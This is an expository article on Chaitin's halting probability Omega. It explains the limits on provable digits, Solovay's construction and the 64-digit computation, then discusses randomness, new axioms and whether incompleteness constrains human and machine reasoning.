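A formal system can prove some digits of Omega, but only finitely many. The theorem applies to any theory T that contains basic arithmetic and is 1-consistent, which means that whenever T proves that a program halts, it does. This requirement is stronger than consistency and weaker than soundness, and it ensures that T proves no false statement about a digit. The statement that a certain digit of Omega is 1 means that, however long we have waited, the running total will again have a 1 in that place. If T proved this and it were false, then from some point on the total would never again have a 1 there, yet T would prove that a search for a later 1 halts, which contradicts 1-consistency.

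As Bédard notes, a theory T that settled too many digits would let us compress Omega. The digits need not be consecutive. Let q be the shortest program that prints instructions for listing the theorems of T, and let K(T) be its length. Consider a computer whose input is j zeros, a 1, the program q and then some further bits. The computer lists the theorems of T until they settle N = K(T) + 2j + 1 digits of Omega. If the furthest of these is in place m, the computer reads the other m − N digits from the rest of its input and prints the first m digits of Omega.

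This input has j + 1 + K(T) + m − N bits, which equals m − j. A universal machine needs a further s bits for the translation prefix, so

m − c < K(first m digits of Ω) ≤ m − j + s.

Hence j is less than s + c. Choosing j = s + c gives a contradiction, so T cannot settle that many digits. T therefore settles at most K(T) + C digits, where C = 2(s + c) depends on the machine but not on T.

Chaitin calculated such a constant, 15,328, for a universal machine based on a version of the programming language LISP. A theory with a complexity of 10,000 bits therefore settles at most 25,328 digits of that machine's Omega. Calude and Chaitin state that a theory that proves the first N digits must have at least N bits of axioms, minus a constant, so there is hardly any better way to obtain the digits than to assume them.

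### A machine for which ZFC proves no digits

K(T) + C is only an upper bound on the number of provable digits, and the true number can be zero. Solovay (1999), in *A Version of Ω for which ZFC cannot Predict a Single Bit*, constructs a universal machine U for which ZFC, if it is 1-consistent, cannot prove the value of any digit of its Omega.

When a program begins with 0, U runs the rest of it on a standard universal machine V, which makes U universal. When a program begins with 1, U searches the theorems of ZFC for one that gives a digit of U's own Omega. The recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own code in this way. If there is no such theorem, the search never ends, so the program never halts.

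Suppose the first such theorem is that the second digit is 1. Omega would then lie either between 0.01 and 0.10 or between 0.11 and 1. Solovay's machine rules out both intervals with the two-bit programs 10 and 11. Program 10 halts if the running total enters the first interval. Halting adds 1/4, the interval's full width, and so pushes Omega out of it. Program 11 does the same for the second interval. The second digit therefore cannot be 1, so ZFC has proved something false, which is impossible if ZFC is 1-consistent. A similar construction works for every other digit, with n-bit programs for the nth digit.

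Since ZFC never proves a digit, no program beginning with 1 halts. The Omega of U is therefore half that of V, so it is less than 1/2 and its first digit is 0. This argument assumes that ZFC is 1-consistent, which ZFC cannot prove, so there is no conflict with the theorem.

Calude extended the result to every Omega number. For an Omega number α below 1/2, the number 2α is also algorithmically random and approachable from below, so some universal machine has 2α as its halting probability. Solovay's construction converts that machine into one with half the halting probability, α, and ZFC proves no digits of the new machine's halting probability.

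If α is above 1/2, its first binary digit is 1. ZFC can always prove this, because finitely many halting programs bring the total above 1/2 and ZFC can verify that each of them halts. The same applies to every 1 before the first 0. Assuming that ZFC is sound about arithmetic, Calude shows that for each Omega number there is a machine for which ZFC can prove these initial 1s and no later digits. For example, if α is between 3/4 and 7/8, its digits begin with 110, and with such a machine ZFC can prove only the first two.

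### Computing 64 digits

Three years after Solovay's paper, Calude, Dinneen and Shu published the first 64 digits of an Omega number:

0000001000000100000110001000011010001111110010111011101000010000

They used a simple programming language adapted from one of Chaitin's, in which each character takes seven bits. They generated all candidate programs of up to 84 bits, ran each for up to 100 instructions, and then proved that those still running would never halt. The only seven-bit program that halts consists of the halt instruction alone, and it accounts for the first 1 in the expansion. Of the 84-bit programs, 2,559,837 halt.

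The contributions of all these programs add up to only a lower bound on Omega, because longer programs also contribute, and enough of them could together change an early digit. Calude and colleagues counted the program beginnings that could still lead to a longer halting program, and showed that all longer programs together contribute less than 2^−68. Digits 65 to 68 of the lower bound are 0111. Adding less than 2^−68 could at most turn them into 1000, which leaves the first 64 digits unchanged, so those digits are certain.

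An earlier attempt had failed because of the choice of machine. Chaitin pointed out that the machine could simulate every other one, but not by adding only a fixed number of bits to each program, so its halting probability was not an Omega number.

In *Exact Approximations of Omega Numbers* (2007), Calude and Dinneen improved the method and applied it to a more compact language with four bits per character. They obtained 43 digits for one version of the machine and 40 for another. Because these are different Omega numbers, the lower counts do not mean the method was worse. An 80-bit program in the compact language has room for 20 characters, compared with 12 in an 84-bit program before. Calude and Dinneen had to check some programs by hand, and they showed that the 43 digits would still be correct if up to 5% of their counts for the longer programs were wrong.

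This method cannot continue indefinitely, because it requires a proof for every program that runs forever. It also does not make Omega useful for solving the halting problem. To get 64 digits, Calude and colleagues had to settle halting for programs of up to 84 bits, but those digits would be enough to settle it only for programs of up to 64 bits.

The 64 computed digits do not contradict Solovay's theorem, which is about a different machine. The computed Omega begins with 0, so by Calude's extension of the theorem, the same number is also the halting probability of another machine, for which ZFC cannot prove even the first digit. ZFC can prove the 64 digits for the first machine, so it cannot prove that the two machines have the same halting probability. Otherwise it could prove the digits for the second machine too. Which digits a theory can prove therefore depends on how we describe the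 number, as well as on the digits and the strength of the theory.

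## Randomness in arithmetic and the limits of a reasoning machine

In *Algorithmic Information Theory* (1987), Chaitin published an equation that translates the digits of Omega into statements about whole numbers. Without such a translation, a mathematician might dismiss Omega as a curiosity of computer science, because ordinary mathematics rarely involves halting probabilities. Gödel had faced a similar problem with his unprovable sentence and had also solved it by writing the sentence as a statement about whole numbers.

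### An equation for the digits of Omega

A Diophantine equation is one whose unknowns must be whole numbers. For example, x² + y² = n has a solution when the parameter n is 5 but not when n is 3. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation of this kind has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no such method exists, because some equation with a parameter k has a solution exactly when the kth computer program halts.

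Chaitin's equation also allows unknowns as exponents, as in x^y. It has about 17,000 variables and is 200 pages long, according to Chaitin's *Randomness in Arithmetic and the Decline and Fall of Reductionism* (1992). One of the variables is a parameter, n, and the equation has infinitely many solutions if the nth digit of Omega is 1 and finitely many if it is 0.

The construction relies on work that James Jones and Matiyasevich published in 1984. They translated programs for a simple kind of computer into exponential Diophantine equations. As Chaitin (2023), in *Philosophical Mathematics*, explains, the resulting equation has exactly one solution if the program halts and none if it runs forever. One can then proceed as follows:

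1. Run every program of up to k bits for k steps, and let T_k be the total that the halting programs contribute to Omega.
2. Write a program that halts if the nth digit of T_k is 1 and otherwise runs forever.
3. Translate this program into an equation containing n and k. It has one solution if the digit is 1 and none if the digit is 0.
4. Treat k as another unknown. For a given n, the number of solutions is now the number of stages k at which the nth digit of the total is 1.

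The nth digit may change many times as the total rises, but it eventually settles. Omega is irrational, so it is greater than the number formed by its first n digits. Once the total passes that number, its first n digits match Omega's and never change again. If the nth digit settles at 1, every later stage adds a solution, so the equation has infinitely many. If it settles at 0, later stages add none, so the equation has finitely many. For example, if the third digit is 1 only at stages 4, 5 and 9, the equation has exactly three solutions for n = 3.

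Chaitin asks whether the equation has infinitely many solutions, because asking whether it has any would not be enough. As with halting, a count of the solvable equations would settle N questions of that simpler kind, so the answers contain only about log₂ N bits of information. Counting does not help with Chaitin's question, since no finite search shows that an equation has infinitely many solutions. By the theorem on the provable digits of Omega, a theory such as ZFC can answer his question for only finitely many values of n.

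According to Barmpalias, the computer scientist Peter Gács was less impressed by such encodings and pointed out that some follow directly from known results and the fact that a program can approximate Omega from below. The same four steps would work for π − 3 and produce an equation whose answers anyone could compute. The unpredictability therefore comes from Omega rather than the equation, but Chaitin's aim was to bring it into arithmetic. Any theory that settled all questions about whole-number equations would also settle every digit of Omega, so the incompleteness extends beyond computer science.

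### Facts that are "true for no reason"

Chaitin concluded that arithmetic contains randomness. In his 1992 lecture he called this an "impenetrable stone wall" and said that God plays dice even in elementary number theory. In 2023 he described the digits of Omega as "an infinite sequence of assertions that are true for no reason".

Chaitin was arguing against Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything true is true for a reason. He says that in mathematics the reason is a proof, which derives a complicated statement from simpler ones. One can always "prove" a digit of Omega by adding it as an axiom, but this involves no reasoning. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin (2005) qualified the claim that the digits are true for no reason, saying instead that they are true for "no reason simpler than themselves".

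Chaitin's theorem says that N bits of axioms cannot settle many more than N digits of Omega, but it does not identify any single digit that has no proof. Calude and colleagues proved the first 64 digits of one Omega number. Those digits have the values they do because certain programs halt and the remaining programs cannot contribute enough to change the result. Every later digit is also determined by which programs halt, but no finite set of axioms explains all the digits.

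The word "random" can also mislead, because chance plays no part in the digits of Omega. Chaitin compares them to quantum measurements, but two identical particles measured in the same way can give different results, whereas the millionth digit of a given Omega never varies. Lipton (2011), in *Random Axioms and Gödel Incompleteness*, distinguishes strings that are random because coin tosses produced them from strings that are intrinsically random because they have no short program. Omega is random only in the second sense, and its digits pass every statistical test that a program can carry out.

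### Compressibility and difficulty

Chaitin also called Omega "a worst case", where reasoning fails completely. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, replied that many problems are harder. Computing the running total is a deterministic way to generate the digits of Omega by trial and error, in a sense that the philosopher Hilary Putnam defined in 1965. The answer for each digit may change finitely many times, and the last answer is correct, but the procedure never indicates which answer is the last.

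Anyone who could solve the halting problem could also compute Omega exactly. To find the first digit, they would ask whether a program that waits for the running total to reach 1/2 ever halts. If it does, the digit is 1. They would then ask the same question about 3/4 if the first digit is 1, or 1/4 if it is 0, and so on.

This ability would not be enough for some other natural problems, such as deciding whether a given program halts on infinitely many inputs, and trial and error does not solve that problem either. Raatikainen makes a similar point about proof. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic every true statement that a particular program never halts. No program can list the axioms of this theory, but the theory proves every digit of Omega. It still cannot prove a fairly simple theorem about finite combinations that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published in 1977.

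Chaitin measures a sequence's compressibility, which depends on how long a program has to be to print the first n digits, whereas Raatikainen measures its difficulty, which depends on what other problems one would need to solve to compute the whole sequence.

The sequence whose nth digit records whether the nth program halts is exactly as hard to compute as Omega, since each can be computed from the other. But a program needs only about 20 bits plus some fixed instructions to produce the first million digits of this sequence, while it needs about a million bits to produce Omega's.

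A sequence can be more difficult than Omega yet far more compressible. One example has the answers to the question about infinitely many inputs in places 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zeros everywhere else. Its first million digits contain only 20 answers, so a short program can print them, but the whole sequence is as difficult as the original problem. Omega is extremely incompressible, as almost all infinite sequences of coin tosses are, but it is no more difficult than the halting problem.

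Raatikainen sees a serious weakness in a definition of randomness that includes sequences a deterministic process can generate in this way. However, the process never produces a digit with a guarantee that it is final, so it does not help compress Omega. His objection is a good reason to be careful with the word "random", but it does not affect the theorem.

### Conjectures as axioms

Because N bits of axioms settle only about N digits of Omega, Chaitin argued, mathematicians need more axioms and should be willing to choose them for their usefulness, as physicists do. As early as 1974, he had described the choice between accepting a regularity because the examples support it and looking for general principles that imply it, which requires long proofs. He calls his view of mathematics "quasi-empirical", a term he took from the philosopher Imre Lakatos.

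His example in 1992 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with many consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. He said a physicist would adopt it as a working assumption. By 2005 he thought mathematicians had already begun to do something similar with versions of the Riemann hypothesis, with projective determinacy (an axiom of set theory), and with the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

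In *The Limits of Reason*, Chaitin (2006) also warned that a computer search may stop just before it reaches a counterexample. He admitted in *The Halting Probability Omega*, a lecture later that year, that he had not made "an absolutely watertight case" for doing mathematics differently.

The step from Omega to these conjectures is the weak point. No finite set of axioms can settle all the digits of Omega, but this does not imply that the Riemann hypothesis is unprovable. Chaitin recognised the difficulty when he wrote of irreducible facts that "the problem is realizing that they are irreducible".

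Computer experiments do not help with Omega either. Urquhart (2001), in *Interesting review of Chaitin*, reports that Gács used a theorem of Leonid Levin to argue that Chaitin's results do not support empirical mathematics. According to Levin's theorem, neither computation nor chance can be expected to increase the information one has about a specific sequence. This limit applies to computer experiments as well as proofs, because the experiments are computations.

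But the case for new axioms does not depend on Omega. *Notes on Chaitin's paper on Goedel's theorem* (1983), a letter to Chaitin from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, points out that Gödel already wanted mathematics to be more like physics. Gödel thought that an axiom's fruitful consequences could be evidence that it is true.

Two results from 2026 test the proposal. In November, a proof found with AI showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true. People who had assumed the hypothesis were right, but it did not need to be an axiom.

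A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. Chaitin had not named this hypothesis, but researchers widely assumed it. It is stronger than the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, which remains open. Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had relied on the hypothesis and lost their support.

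Mathematicians had proved theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this problem is hard". Those theorems are still correct after the refutation, but they no longer show that anything is hard. If mathematicians had instead added the hypothesis to their axioms, the refutation would have made the system inconsistent. Chaitin accepted that mathematicians who worked like physicists would sometimes have to retract an assumption, and this is much easier when every result states what it assumes.

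### Whether the theorems limit a reasoning machine

Some people see Chaitin's theorems as evidence that machines will never equal human reasoning. In Mind Matters' *The Chaitin Interview III*, from March 2021, the interviewer Robert J. Marks said that his research centre uses algorithmic information theory to support the idea that humans will always be able to do things machines cannot. An argument from Chaitin's theorems to this conclusion needs four premises:

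1. The machine follows fixed rules, so a program of some length N lists everything it will ever assert.
2. Everything it asserts about complexity and Omega is true.
3. Such a machine cannot certify complexity much above N, or settle many more than N digits of Omega.
4. People have no such limit.

Chaitin's theorems establish only the third premise. The first is true of any deterministic program that runs without outside input, including a neural network. Chaitin (2023) distinguishes "Algorithms 1.0", written in programming languages, from "Algorithms 2.0", embodied in neural nets, but a trained network is still a program, and its parameters count towards its length. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has an N of about 16 billion. The theorems do not rule out such a network certifying complexity up to roughly that level, but they do not imply that it can.

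The second premise excludes machines that make mistakes. Suppose a machine tosses a million coins and asserts that the resulting string has a complexity of at least 999,980. It will be wrong less than once in a million attempts. The theorems limit what a machine can assert without any risk of error, and human mathematicians are not free of that risk either.

The theorems do not support the fourth premise. Nobody has a method for proving that long records of coin tosses are complex. If a program could simulate everything a mathematician does, the limits would apply to the mathematician too. Evidence that no program could do so would have to come from outside the theorems, and the physicist Roger Penrose has looked for it in quantum effects in the brain.

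### Data, new axioms and coin tosses

A machine that learns from data can exceed the limit set by its original N-bit program. If it reads D bits of data, the limit rises to about N + D, because a single program could contain both the machine and the data. A machine that receives a million digits of Omega can repeat them, but something else would have to supply them.

In *Forbidden Information*, Levin argues that no physical source could supply them. Under his Independence Postulate, if a sequence X can be defined mathematically in n bits, and a sequence Y can be found in the physical world with k bits of directions, then X and Y have fewer than n + k + c bits of information in common, where c is a small constant.

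Y could be the contents of a library or everything a mathematician ever writes. Both are easy to locate, so neither could contain much information about Omega. If the postulate is true, the limit also applies to human insight. Levin acknowledges that the postulate cannot be proved and compares it to the physical principle that one cannot generate power from uniform heat.

A machine can also add axioms as it goes. It could start with Peano arithmetic, add the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, then add the statement that the new system is consistent, and so on, making each system stronger than the last. But if a fixed rule produces the axioms, one program lists the theorems of all these systems, so the original limit still applies. Any axioms supplied from outside count as part of the machine's data.

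Coin tosses make more of a difference, because they can do things no deterministic program can. No program can keep producing ever longer strings that can't be compressed to half their length, but repeated coin tosses do this easily. Levin also describes an artificial theory that no program can complete, meaning that no program can consistently decide every statement the theory leaves open. Choosing randomly between pairs of axioms completes this theory with 99% probability.

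The same method fails for Peano arithmetic. Levin proves that in any completion of it, the answers to n-bit questions must contain nearly n bits of information about an Omega number. Coin tosses have only about a 2^−n chance of containing that much information about a specific sequence. The chance that they answer all the n-bit questions consistently therefore shrinks at roughly this rate as n grows.

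Lipton considered a more modest use of chance, in which one tosses n coins and adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom that the resulting string has a complexity of at least n − k. Apart from a small constant that depends on the machine, the probability that this axiom is false is at most 2^−k. If k increases slowly with n, one can add such an axiom for every length and keep the total risk of a false one below one in a thousand. The enlarged system then proves arbitrarily high lower bounds on complexity, and all of them are very probably true. Chaitin's theorem does not apply, because no program lists the axioms.

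Lipton asked whether such a system could prove anything else of interest. Alexander Shen answered in a comment that it almost certainly could not prove any particular statement that was unprovable without the new axiom. Let A be a statement that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, and let the new axiom be "r is complex" for a random string r, with "complex" defined so that the axiom is false for fewer than a fraction ε of strings. Suppose the axiom implied A for more than a fraction ε of strings. Peano arithmetic can prove, by counting, that at least one of these strings is complex, so it could already prove A, which is a contradiction. The chance that a random axiom leads to a proof of A is therefore at most ε.

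Coin tosses can thus remove the limit on provable complexity without making the system noticeably better at proving anything else. Conversely, a system with a low limit can prove a great deal of mathematics. The 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory has a table of only about 4,300 bits, yet it goes through every possible proof. A similar program could print every theorem of set theory, including nearly all the mathematics that people use.

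The obstacle is time, which Chaitin's measure of complexity ignores. A useful mathematician, human or machine, has to find interesting proofs quickly, and the theorems place no limit on how well either can do this.

### Chaitin on creativity and AI

Chaitin has long held that mathematics needs creativity. In *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* (2004), he wrote that mathematicians cannot make progress by mechanically deducing the consequences of fixed principles. In the March 2021 interview, he told Marks that humans "will always be better at creativity". While discussing software that checks proofs, he also said that computers "are not doing wonderful new mathematics". That second remark is now out of date, because AI has found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

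Marks also asked Chaitin about Penrose's view that creativity is not computable. The site published the exchange as *Why Human Creativity Is Not Computable*, but Chaitin's answer was more limited. He said an algorithm for creativity would defeat itself, because once we know how to do something, it is no longer creative. He thought it might still be possible to prove theorems about creativity, just as one can prove that most numbers are random without being able to identify one. By his definition, a human method also stops being creative once people understand it, so the argument does not distinguish people from machines.

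By December 2023 Chaitin's tone had changed. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used to say that humans were creating a silicon-based form of life to replace themselves, and Chaitin wrote that the success of neural networks had made this "a real possibility". He wondered whether people could understand what an artificial superintelligence discovered, and suggested that such systems might offer new insight into the questions about incompleteness he had spent his life studying.
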